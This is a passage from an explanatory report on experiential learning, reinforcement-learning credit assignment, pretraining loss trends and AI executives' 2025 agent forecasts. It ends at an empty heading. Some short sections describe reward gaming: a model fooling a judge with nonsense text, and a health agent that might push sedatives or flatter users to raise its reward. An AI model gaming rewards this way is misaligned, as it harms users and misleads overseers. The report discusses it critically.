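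## The era-of-experience thesis: learning from an agent's own actions

Files of notes and instructions contain only what a person or model thought to write down. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) proposed that agents should instead learn mostly from the results of their own actions. David Silver had led development of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The essay appeared in April, and Sutton gave Patel a stronger version of the argument in September.

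### Data that improves with the agent

Silver and Sutton thought developers had already used, or would soon use, most of the high-quality human text that could still improve a strong model. More text also could not teach a model what people have not yet discovered, such as a new theorem. An agent that learns by acting keeps producing new data, which becomes more advanced as the agent improves.

Silver and Sutton's best evidence was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 proofs by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Earlier systems had learned Go, chess and video games by playing them, but always in a closed world with an exact score. Language models could handle a much wider range of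 tasks, but Silver and Sutton argued that the field had given up agents' ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They wanted agents that combined this ability with the range of language models.

Silver and Sutton's most frequent example is a health assistant that would connect to the user's wearable devices and follow their sleep, activity and eating for many months. They call this a stream of experience. By contrast, when someone asks a chatbot how to get fit, they read one answer and the model gets no sign of whether the advice helped. Tracking the user for months matters because good advice can make someone feel worse at first, as when hard exercise leaves them tired for a week.

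The assistant's reward would be based on results, calculated from resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. Companies often train models instead on the opinion of an expert who reads the advice and decides whether it is good. The expert never sees the effects of the advice, so the model can't learn anything better than what experts already believe. The assistant would get credit for a routine that worked even if no expert would have recommended it. Silver and Sutton call rewards based on results "grounded". A person's opinion can also be grounded if it reports a result, such as when someone says a cake was tasty after eating it rather than judging the recipe.

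Before giving advice, the assistant would use a world model to predict the consequences of its actions. It might predict how the user's heart rate and sleep would change if it suggested a local gym or a health podcast, then choose the better suggestion. It would then correct its world model wherever later readings differed from the prediction.

AlphaProof is strong evidence that this works when a program can check every attempt exactly, but weak evidence that it would work for the health assistant. The assistant might wait weeks for a change in someone's heart rate and then be unable to tell whether its advice or warmer weather caused it. Silver and Sutton reported no experiment with such an assistant. They still thought existing technology was a strong enough foundation, given the right algorithms, and called the new era imminent. That was much more optimistic than Karpathy's estimate of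 a decade.

### Sutton's case against language models

The phrase "dead end" comes from Patel, who used it in the title of the Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Sutton. Sutton said that language models were "starting in the wrong place", because they have no goal. A chess program eventually wins or loses, which shows whether it played well. Pre-training shows a model what somebody wrote in a given situation but not what happened as a result, so it provides no way to tell a good reply from a bad one. Sutton concluded that the model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what the world will do.

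Patel replied that models could already pursue the goal of solving hard mathematics problems, and that one had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a model can work out the consequences of known rules, but has to learn about the physical world from experience. The distinction is fair, but AI companies add reinforcement learning after pre-training, and any task with a score supplies a goal of the kind Sutton wants. His objection is therefore much stronger against pre-training alone than against an agent that has also practiced repairing code.

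Sutton also made a historical argument, from his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", that methods that make good use of more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. AlphaGo, which began by studying human games, lost to its successor AlphaZero, which learned only by playing itself. Sutton accepted that starting with human knowledge need not do harm in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start there have always become locked into it. This is a prediction about researchers, and it doesn't establish any limit on what language models can become.

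In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimated that language skill makes up 20 to 25 percent of intelligence. Javed said any amount of pre-training was fine as long as the model could keep learning afterward, which is close to Karpathy's complaint about continual learning. But Javed didn't think a company could simply add this ability to an existing model, because his algorithms have to learn how to learn from the start of training.

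### Animals and ghosts

Karpathy (2025) replied to Sutton on 1 October in *Animals vs Ghosts*. He agreed that nobody had a single algorithm that could learn everything from experience alone, and he asked whether one exists. People who think one does usually point to animals or to AlphaZero, which learned to play Go. Karpathy called Go a harder version of tic-tac-toe and thought it was too simple and closed to settle the question.

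Karpathy argued that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. If it twitched its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learning system does at first, "it wouldn't get very far at all." He thinks evolution has stored a good starting point in the zebra's DNA, and that much of what looks like learning is the brain maturing. Silver has used a human baby to make nearly the opposite point. In a talk described by Physics World, he showed a sped-up video of a baby crawling around a room, picking up toys and putting them down. Babies do learn by trying things, but they also inherit a great deal.

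AI developers can't rerun evolution, so they pre-train models on data from the internet. Karpathy calls this "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give billions of weights a reasonable starting point before reinforcement learning begins. Because the resulting models imitate human documents, he says the field is summoning ghosts, not building animals. He says these ghosts might always be different from animals but still be extremely useful, as planes are different from birds.

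Patel saw a weakness in comparing pre-training to evolution. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes of information, while the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 take up about 140 gigabytes. Evolution can't have specified every connection in a brain, so it seems to supply a way of learning more than it supplies knowledge. Karpathy accepted that DNA must encode some learning algorithms, but answered that pre-training also supplies a way of learning, called in-context learning.

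Results so far favor Karpathy. His own attempt to train web agents without a language model failed, and the useful agents of 2026 were all pre-trained first. Even AlphaProof began with human proofs. This doesn't rule out a better method that starts without text, because few people have tried one on a similar budget.

### Three successes in a hundred attempts

Karpathy was just as critical of the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. He told Patel that it is "terrible", but that everything before it was much worse. In his example, a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem, and three reach the answer in the back of the book. Training then makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong ones.

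The same can happen with the coupon bug. Suppose one of three successful attempts began by rewriting the tax calculation, which had nothing to do with coupons. The tests failed, so the agent restored the old code and then found the duplicated line. Because the tests passed in the end, the training program rewards the mistaken rewrite as much as the repair.

Averaging over many attempts reduces the damage. A common method scores each attempt by how far it is above or below the average. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the average here is 0.03, so every step in a successful attempt gets 0.97 and every step in a failed one gets −0.03. If n attempts include a particular step, and a share s of those attempts succeed, the step's total is:

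n × (s − 0.03)

If 51 attempts rewrote the tax calculation and one succeeded, the total is −0.53, and training discourages the detour. If only 11 attempts did so and one happened to succeed, the total is +0.67, and training encourages it. The method works because such accidents mostly even out over enough attempts, but running that many attempts costs money.

Karpathy called reinforcement learning "sucking supervision through a straw" because a model may take thousands of steps and get back a single pass or fail. When only 3 percent of attempts pass, that result carries about 0.2 bits of information on average. A person who solved the problem would review the work and decide which parts had gone well. He doubts that people use reinforcement learning much for intellectual tasks, though he thinks they may use it for physical ones such as throwing a ball through a hoop.

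This complaint is weaker against the kind of reinforcement learning Sutton favors. When Patel suggested that a reward contains too little information to teach someone a job, Sutton answered that an agent also learns from everything it observes, by building a model of what its actions do. But in 2026 Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the field had no examples of a system learning such a model and then planning with it. That claim is too strong, because DeepMind's MuZero did this for board games and Atari games. Javed narrowed the claim to models whose abstractions the system had discovered itself. Neither gave an example from anything like office work.

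### A judge that gave full marks to nonsense

An obvious remedy is to score every step, which researchers call process supervision. But steps are hard to score automatically. A program can easily check a final answer against a known one, but there is no answer key for a half-finished solution. Companies have therefore tried using another language model to score the partial work.

Karpathy described a training run in which a model judge failed. The judge was grading a student model's solutions to mathematics problems when the scores suddenly jumped to perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge's own training had included nothing like this string, and it happened to give it full marks. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the student model could exploit the judge without understanding it.

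Developers can add the nonsense to the judge's training examples and mark it wrong, but the new judge will have other blind spots. Karpathy thought training against a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. He suspected that the blind spots would get harder to find with each repair. This is one anecdote without a date or a named model. The judge in it was grading whole solutions, and judging half-finished ones is probably harder.

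### Value functions

Sutskever's partial answer was a value function, which estimates from the current position how well things are likely to turn out. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it before the game ends. Sutskever told Patel that a model should be able to learn the same way when it spends a thousand steps on one approach to a programming problem and concludes that the approach is unpromising. Training could then discourage choosing that approach without waiting for a final answer.

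Sutton invented a standard way of doing this, called temporal difference learning. In its simplest form, it credits each step with how much the estimate changes after it. The made-up estimates below show how this would work for the successful attempt with the tax detour.

| What the agent does | Estimated chance of success afterward | Credit with a value function | Credit from the result alone |
|---|---|---|---|
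| Starts work | 3% | none | none |
| Rewrites the tax calculation | 1% | −2 | +97 |
| Restores the old code | 3% | +2 | +97 |
| Finds the duplicated line | 30% | +27 | +97 |
| Deletes it | 95% | +65 | +97 |
| Runs the tests, which pass | 100% | +5 | +97 |

The credits in the third column add up to 97, the difference between the 3 percent chance of success at the start and 100 percent at the end. The value function has divided the final score among the steps that contributed to it, and the credits for the detour add up to zero.

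A training program can learn these estimates from the results of earlier attempts. Because real results keep correcting them, a value function should be harder to fool than a judge that is never checked against outcomes. But it may be hard to learn. Patel mentioned a DeepSeek paper which argued that attempts vary so widely that a model can't easily predict how a half-finished one will end. For example, programmers often follow a wrong idea for a while and then go back. Sutskever said the argument showed a "lack of faith in deep learning" and expected value functions to prove useful. But he also said that anything they make possible can be done without them, just more slowly, and he considered poor generalization the deeper problem. Karpathy was not convinced that temporal difference learning explains how someone learns from building a company, where the result may take ten years.

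Sutskever suspects that emotions do part of this job in people. He had read about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. This slightly supports Karpathy's remark about the missing amygdala, but it is only one case recalled from memory, and a value function in a computer doesn't need feelings.

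### Gaming a reward from the world

An agent can still game a reward measured in the world, even though there is no model judge to fool. If the health assistant is rewarded more when the user sleeps longer, it could learn to recommend sedatives. The wearable device would record the extra sleep correctly, but the user would be worse off.

Silver and Sutton answer that the reward should change. The user would state a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a separate neural network would choose and combine the signals that make up the reward. The user's reports of satisfaction would adjust that network over time. If the user complained of feeling groggy, the network could learn to give less weight to sleep. They apply this even to the familiar example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, arguing that signs of human concern could change the reward before the AI used up the Earth's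 resources. They also expect slow real-world trials, such as drug trials, to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

This is a reasonable way to handle mistakes that people notice in time and can undo. But satisfaction is also a signal that an agent could raise by flattering the user or hiding bad news. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a response to the essay, says that Silver and Sutton do not explain which observations should become rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict. They do acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect alignment, that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents which stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to interpret.

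### What developers have built

Researchers at Meta and elsewhere took a small step toward this kind of learning in October 2025, with a method they called early experience. The agent starts from examples of an expert's work, tries other actions at the same points and records what happens. It then trains on those results, either by learning to predict them or by writing explanations of why the expert's choice was better. The method needs no reward, so it avoids the problem of scoring. In eight test environments, it generally produced better agents than copying the expert alone. But it depends on expert examples, and the agent stops learning before anyone uses it.

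Some coding products do learn from live use. Javed's examples were Cursor's autocomplete and its Composer model. As he understands it, Cursor gathers data from a very large number of users and then updates the model in one batch. Programmers provide a grounded signal when they keep or reject a suggestion, without any extra effort, and large batches help prevent the model from losing what it has already learned. The drawback is that one customer's preferences have very little influence among those of 100,000 others.

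Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, may provide the most direct test of whether an agent can do without human text. Huang and Lin, whose firm, Sequoia, invested in the company, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that its planned "superlearner" will discover all its knowledge through experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe according to Fortune (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reported that the company would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Ineffable has so far announced funding, computers and staff, but no results.

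Oak Lab is at an earlier stage. Sutton hopes to have a greatly improved form of continual learning within a couple of years. Javed thinks a trillion-weight system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts could be possible in five to ten years. He also expects the new methods to do worse than existing ones at first, and he thinks the large AI companies won't pursue them for that reason, since they have products to sell.

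## The claim that research was replacing scaling

Ilya Sutskever also thought the large AI companies were neglecting new methods, but he blamed the success of scaling. He told Patel that it had "sucked out all the air in the room" and that everyone had begun doing the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas.

He used "age of research" to mean a period like 2012 to 2020, when people tried one thing after another and looked for interesting results. The age of scaling began after GPT-3, when the field became convinced that larger models would be better. He expected the age of research to return after 2025, "just with big computers".

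### What a scaling recipe promises

A scaling recipe is a known list of inputs with a predictable return. For pre-training, the inputs are computing, data and a network of a suitable size. The return is a lower loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Researchers found that loss falls along a simple curve as computing increases, roughly:

loss = E + A / C^α

Here C is the amount of computing, E is the loss that no amount of computing would remove, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If α is 0.1, a hundred times as much computing removes 37 percent of the loss above E. Another hundredfold increase removes 37 percent of what is left, or 23 percent of the original amount. The gains shrink, but a company can roughly predict them before it spends the money.

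Sutskever said companies love the scaling recipe because the risk is so low. Telling researchers to come up with something is much harder to justify. But the recipe predicts only a model's loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

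### Why Sutskever thought it would not be enough

His simplest reason was that data is finite, so pre-training must eventually run out of it. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the public data and public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If companies can't find more good text, and text written by models is a poor substitute, they will lose the larger of these two sources of progress.

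Patel and Han had no particular reason to expect this, and they didn't test text written by models. They also warn that small models probably gain more than large ones from carefully chosen data. A large model has room for a lot of mediocre text and may do better with more of it.

Sutskever also doubted that scale alone would achieve what people hoped. He said AI would certainly be different with a hundred times more scale, but he didn't believe that "everything would be transformed". He gave no calculation, and the curve can't be used to make one because it doesn't show what a model with a given loss can do.

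He thought the most fundamental reason was that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". One symptom was that they scored well on tests but did disappointing work. More of the same training would give them more knowledge and practice, but they would still need far too many examples to learn anything new.

By then, companies were already scaling reinforcement learning, and Sutskever had read on Twitter that they were spending more computing on it than on pre-training. He was reluctant to call this scaling because a model learns rather little from each long attempt, and there might be a more productive way to use the computers, perhaps with value functions.

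His conclusion that the field needs new ideas follows if the goal is a machine that learns as well as a person, but not if the goal is an agent that does useful work, since a company can often make up for slow learning with more practice. He and Patel agreed that models were already better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding, and worse only at learning them. The new proofs of October 2026 showed that a model could need vastly more practice than any mathematician and still solve problems that mathematicians had not.

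### Who can afford the research

Sutskever argued that testing a new idea doesn't take the largest computers. AlexNet ran on two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 2017-era GPUs, which he guessed would equal about two modern ones. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had tried it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A company with fifty promising ideas may therefore need a lot of computing to learn which of them is the next transformer.

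The claim mattered to Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion and had no product. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that larger companies use much of their computing to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects, so the gap in computing for research was smaller than it looked. He may be right, but his company could hardly compete on scale, and it had been raising money at a valuation of $32 billion on the promise of a different technical approach.

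### The argument from human learning

Sutskever's best evidence that a better method exists is that people seem to have one. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever admitted that this proves little by itself, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving. He thought that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive.

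Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people are still good at learning them, Sutskever argued, then people "might have just better machine learning, period". Their advantage would be a better general way of learning, not only inherited knowledge about particular things.

The inference is plausible, but there are other explanations. People can use old abilities to learn new subjects, such as a sense of space to learn geometry. They also designed mathematical notation and programming languages to suit human minds, and mostly abandoned the ones that were too hard to read. Even good programmers struggle to read Brainfuck, so some of their skill comes from the fit between the language and the person. Sutskever's third example, language, is the weakest, because people have been talking for long enough that evolution may well have adapted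 them to it.

The claim that people learn mathematics reliably is also generous, since many study it for ten years, with teachers and textbooks, and still have trouble with fractions. But even a mediocre student learns from a tiny share of the examples that a model is trained on, so the difference in efficiency is real, and the objections are about its cause. Evolution might have given people a few very broad expectations, such as that objects last and events have causes. These would help with almost any subject, and their effects would be hard to tell apart from those of a better learning method.

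Sutskever himself said that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, and that if this matters, a human-like learner could be harder to build. It would also weaken his use of the human example, because people might then learn well partly because their brains have much more computing power, which is an argument for more scale.

He said that human learning points to some principle of machine learning, and that he had opinions about it but circumstances kept him from discussing it. People are good evidence that efficient learning is possible, but they don't show that one missing idea explains it, or how long that idea would take to find.

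### What he predicted

In the interview, Sutskever said that what companies were doing would "go some distance and then peter out", but immediately added that it would continue to improve without being "it". Many listeners noticed only the first remark. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing gains but something important would still be missing. This repeats his second remark and is probably the fairest statement of his view.

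Patel asked when to expect a system that could learn as well as a human and, as a result, become superhuman. Sutskever answered, "I think like 5 to 20," and confirmed that he meant years. Counting from November 2025, that is 2030 to 2045. He didn't explain how he reached this range.

He also said that companies could earn "stupendous revenue" even after their approach stalled, so higher sales or better test scores are weak evidence against him. The evidence would be strong if one of these companies made a product that learned a new job as quickly as a person does.

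### Gemini 3 and the growth of reinforcement learning

Google released Gemini 3 Pro a week before the interview appeared. It scored 153.1 on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, ahead of GPT-5 Pro at 150.3. Sutskever mentioned reports that Google had found a way to get more out of pre-training, but he didn't change his argument. The index doesn't separate the effect of pre-training from that of everything else a company does, so a higher score can't establish whether he should have. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed Gemini 3 within a month.

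The evidence on reinforcement learning is clearer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explains that post-training had been a small part of the total, and that scaling it up brought huge returns.

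Epoch AI also found that three of four measures of AI capability sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. Progress continued at its earlier rate on the fourth, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of work, which may be why progress there did not speed up. If so, the result gives some support to Sutskever's complaint that training in one area carries over poorly to others.

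The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the second increase might be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later at Anthropic. METR attributed most of that increase to AI helping with research, and the two explanations can't both account for all of it.

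Reasoning models do not fit neatly into Sutskever's periods, because they came from both an idea and a great deal of scaling, in the middle of what he called the age of scaling. Somebody had to discover that the training method behind them worked, and Sutskever noted that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did not need an enormous amount of computing. Companies then scaled up the method as fast as they could.

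### OpenAI's loss record

A year after the interview, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured as log-perplexity. This is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to each token in a text, based on the tokens before it. A lower figure means better predictions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", in which the model is given the first three words and the researcher looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate".

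overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Converted back, GPT-4 gave the right token a typical probability of about 40 percent, and the later model about 47 percent. That looks like a small improvement for the difference between a chatbot and a mathematician, though reinforcement learning contributed as well.

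The evidence up to the day Sutskever spoke supports his claim. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pre-training loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except with GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training.

Then the loss began to fall faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, and the lines met in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to the mathematics model's 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate and takes one year at the new rate.

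Some of this could be an artifact. OpenAI measured the loss on a fairly small sample of its own code, and Toby Ord suspected that the measurement method had produced the graph's shape. After GPT-4, the company also changed how its models split text into tokens, which can affect the comparison. But that change came long before 2026, so it can't easily explain a bend in February of that year. Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) published a curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and their loss also fell over time.

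### Do the faster gains count against him?

On the standard curve, if a company's computing grows by the same factor every year, its loss should fall a little less each year. A sevenfold acceleration means that OpenAI either suddenly used far more computing or found a better recipe.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI's gain came from both research and scale. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. When it fixed the problem, it could apply all of those improvements at once and also use computers it had not been able to exploit. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving together. If gw is right, the steep line is partly a delayed gain and may not last. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training computation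 in place of dates, which would help to separate the two causes. If the new models fell on the old curve, the gain would be from scale, and if they fell below it, from research.

Research continued throughout the age of scaling. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that average held from 2020 to 2023, a company could match a 2020 result in 2023 with about one twenty-third of the computing. Much of this research also made scaling possible. Patel and Han say that better model designs were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down.

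Improvement faster than the curve therefore does not by itself show that Sutskever was right. If slow progress shows that scaling has run out and fast progress shows that research has returned, no result could prove him wrong. He wanted a different way to train models, not just better pre-training. What is publicly known about the gains of 2026 suggests that they came from the same two stages, pre-training and reinforcement learning, done better and with more computing.

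On that reading, the 2026 evidence counts against Sutskever's suggestion that the existing approach had only some distance left to go, since the approach produced new mathematics within a year. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) takes nearly the opposite view to Sutskever's. He argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Yet Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. OpenAI would have less need of such breakthroughs if it expected more computing to be enough.

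Parts of model development other than pre-training also keep improving. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models with the same pre-training loss and found that newer ones were more capable. At equal loss, scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models may behave differently.

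None of these measurements tests the claim Sutskever cared about most, that models need far more examples than people do to learn the same thing. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after training on an enormous amount of it. A model could improve greatly on that measure and still need thousands of examples to learn what a person learns from ten. A direct test would give new models and people the same few examples of an unfamiliar skill, compare how well they learned it, and repeat this each year to see whether the gap was closing.

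## How AI company leaders talked about agents during 2025

Karpathy's "decade of agents" was partly a response to company leaders. Several of them changed their message during 2025, but in different ways and not always toward caution.

Suppose the owner of the online shop announces in January that an agent will run the checkout by summer. If she admits in June that she no longer thinks agents can do it, she has changed her belief. If she says it will happen by Christmas instead, she has moved the date. If she says the agent already runs the checkout because it answers emails about it, she has changed what she means by running the checkout. If she repeats the promise but adds that it could fail, she has only softened her tone.

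### January to March: a digital workforce

In early January, Sam Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce in 2025 and materially affect companies' output. The words "may" and "first" make the prediction easy to defend, since a handful of agents would be enough, but a material effect on output is a demanding test. Altman had softened his tone by 20 January, when Fortune (2025) reported that he had asked fans to lower their expectations "100x" after rumors spread that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

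On 9 February, Altman (2025) wrote that agents would "eventually" feel like virtual co-workers, but he did not say when. He described a future software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and be "surprisingly bad" at some things, though a company could run a million of them. His description is much closer to what Karpathy told students in June than to the January slogan.

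Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the broadest claim at the CES trade show in January, when he called agents "the new digital workforce" and predicted that every company's IT department would become the agents' HR department, according to Fortune (2025). TelecomTV's *Nvidia CEO ushers in the ‘agentic AI’ era* (2025) reported that he valued the opportunity at several trillion dollars. He was using "agent" in the employee sense, but he gave no date by which his prediction could be checked.

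Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its competitors would "probably" have an AI in 2025 that could work as a mid-level engineer, Fortune (2025) reported. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), on 29 January, he said that building such an agent would become possible in 2025. When an analyst asked about new products, he said that he did not expect an AI engineer to be widely deployed that year and that the "much more dramatic change" would come in 2026 and beyond. He also said that Meta wanted the agent mainly to advance its own AI research, not to sell it.

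Dario Amodei's forecast is the easiest to check. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March, he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. He still expected programmers to specify what the code should do, as Fortune (2025) noted, and the Council's transcript shows that he acknowledged "I could just be wrong". His forecast was about the share of code that AI would write. That doesn't require an agent in either sense, because an autocomplete tool could write most of a program while a person made every decision.

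### April to August: the agents have arrived

In April Zuckerberg predicted that AI would write most of Meta's code within 12 to 18 months. He was describing a system that would go beyond autocomplete, taking a goal from an engineer, running tests, finding problems and writing better code than a very good member of the team. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* (2025) said that the goalposts had moved since the Rogan interview. That criticism is only partly fair, because building one agent that can do an engineer's work is different from having agents write most of a company's code, and Zuckerberg had already told investors in January to expect the larger change from 2026.

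Altman changed the definition more clearly. On 10 June he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". In January his test had been whether agents changed the output of companies. Coding agents in the tool-loop sense could already pass the new test. He was bolder elsewhere in the essay, writing that "the takeoff has started" and that he expected systems that could work out novel insights in 2026 and robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. The forecast about insights came true no later than the new mathematics of 2026.

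Altman's remarks at product launches were more cautious. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July, he called it experimental and advised against using it yet for anything high-stakes. At the launch of GPT-5 in August, he said the model still lacked something important, the ability to keep learning after deployment. Karpathy made the same complaint two months later.

### September to November: interns, amplifiers and missing breakthroughs

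Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came closest to agreeing with Karpathy. At a conference in September he said that models still lacked consistency and continual learning, that AGI probably needed one or two more breakthroughs, and that it might be five to ten years away. In January he had said three to five years, and in the autumn of 2024 about ten. He sets a high bar for AGI, so none of these estimates is a forecast for an agent that can do one office job.

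On 17 October, the day Karpathy's interview appeared, Altman gave a live interview, published as *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). According to *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* (Trencseni, 2025), Altman half-joked that OpenAI would have failed if it were not the first major company with an AI chief executive, and he took seriously the idea of AI running whole divisions within a few years. He also imagined agents replacing most coordination through email and Slack, but said that even OpenAI did not use such an agent yet.

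Eleven days later, Altman announced two internal goals for OpenAI: an automated research intern by September 2026, using hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He warned that the company might completely fail to meet them. He also said he would rather define the automated researcher than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. This was another change of definition, but a helpful one, because people can more easily check whether a company has built a research assistant than whether it has built AGI. However, TechRadar had to guess what an "intern" would be able to do.

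Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, spoke to Patel in November. In Trencseni's summary, he called AI a "cognitive amplifier" that helps people work, and compared it to an Industrial Revolution compressed into 20 or 25 years. He hardly discussed what AI couldn't yet do. He thought the main obstacle was change management, meaning that companies have to reorganize their work before they get much from a tool like Microsoft's Copilot. On this view, agents could spread slowly even if they were already good.

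Patel doubts explanations of this kind, and he challenged Amodei on them a few months later in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He argued that companies hire people all the time, although hiring is slow and risky, while an AI can read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a manager can copy one that has already proved itself. If companies still prefer people, he said, the AI must lack something. Amodei answered that even Claude Code, which a programmer can install easily, reaches large companies months after startups because lawyers and security staff have to approve it first. This is a good explanation for a delay of months but would be a poor one for a delay of ten years.

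| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Sense of "agent" | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January | Agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Employee | Compare the output of companies with and without agents |
| Huang, January | Agents are the new digital workforce | None | Employee | Impossible without a date |
| Zuckerberg, January | Companies can build an agent as good as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Employee, in coding only | Give an agent such an engineer's work |
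| Amodei, March | AI writes 90% of code, then perhaps nearly all | June to September 2025, then March 2026 | Neither | Count code at many companies |
| Zuckerberg, April | AI writes most of Meta's code | April to October 2026 | Tool loop | Count code at Meta |
| Altman, June | Agents can do real cognitive work | Already true | Tool loop | Find one that does |
| Hassabis, September | AGI, after one or two breakthroughs | 2030 to 2035 | Neither | Test a system on the abilities he lists |
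| Altman, October | A research intern, then a full researcher | September 2026, then March 2028 | Employee in name | Outside tests on research tasks |
| Nadella, November | AI amplifies people's work | 20 to 25 years | Tool that assists employees | Productivity statistics |

### Who retreated?

In an interview published on 15 October, Huang still expected companies to license some "digital humans" and hire others, and he repeated his line about the HR department almost word for word, as Business Chief's *Jensen Huang* reports. His examples included AI nurses, accountants and lawyers.

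Amodei didn't retreat either, but he narrowed his forecast to defend it. In March 2025 he had spoken about code in general, but in February 2026 he told Patel that AI was writing 90 percent of code "at least at some places", including Anthropic. For the industry as a whole, the forecast almost certainly failed. At Google, AI was writing most of the production code by October 2026, more than a year after his deadline, and "most" could mean well under 90 percent. He also told Patel that he had made the prediction eight or nine months earlier. It had been about eleven, so his account makes the deadline seem later than it was.

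Altman is the hardest to classify because he moved in both directions. He lowered the standard for agents in June and added warnings in July and October, but he also talked about AI executives in the same month that he set the research goals. None of this shows that he had become less confident about AI overall. Zuckerberg kept roughly the same schedule throughout. One interview isn't enough to tell whether Nadella changed his mind. Of the six, only Hassabis gave a noticeably later date, and it was close to his estimate from a year before.

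### Why the message changed

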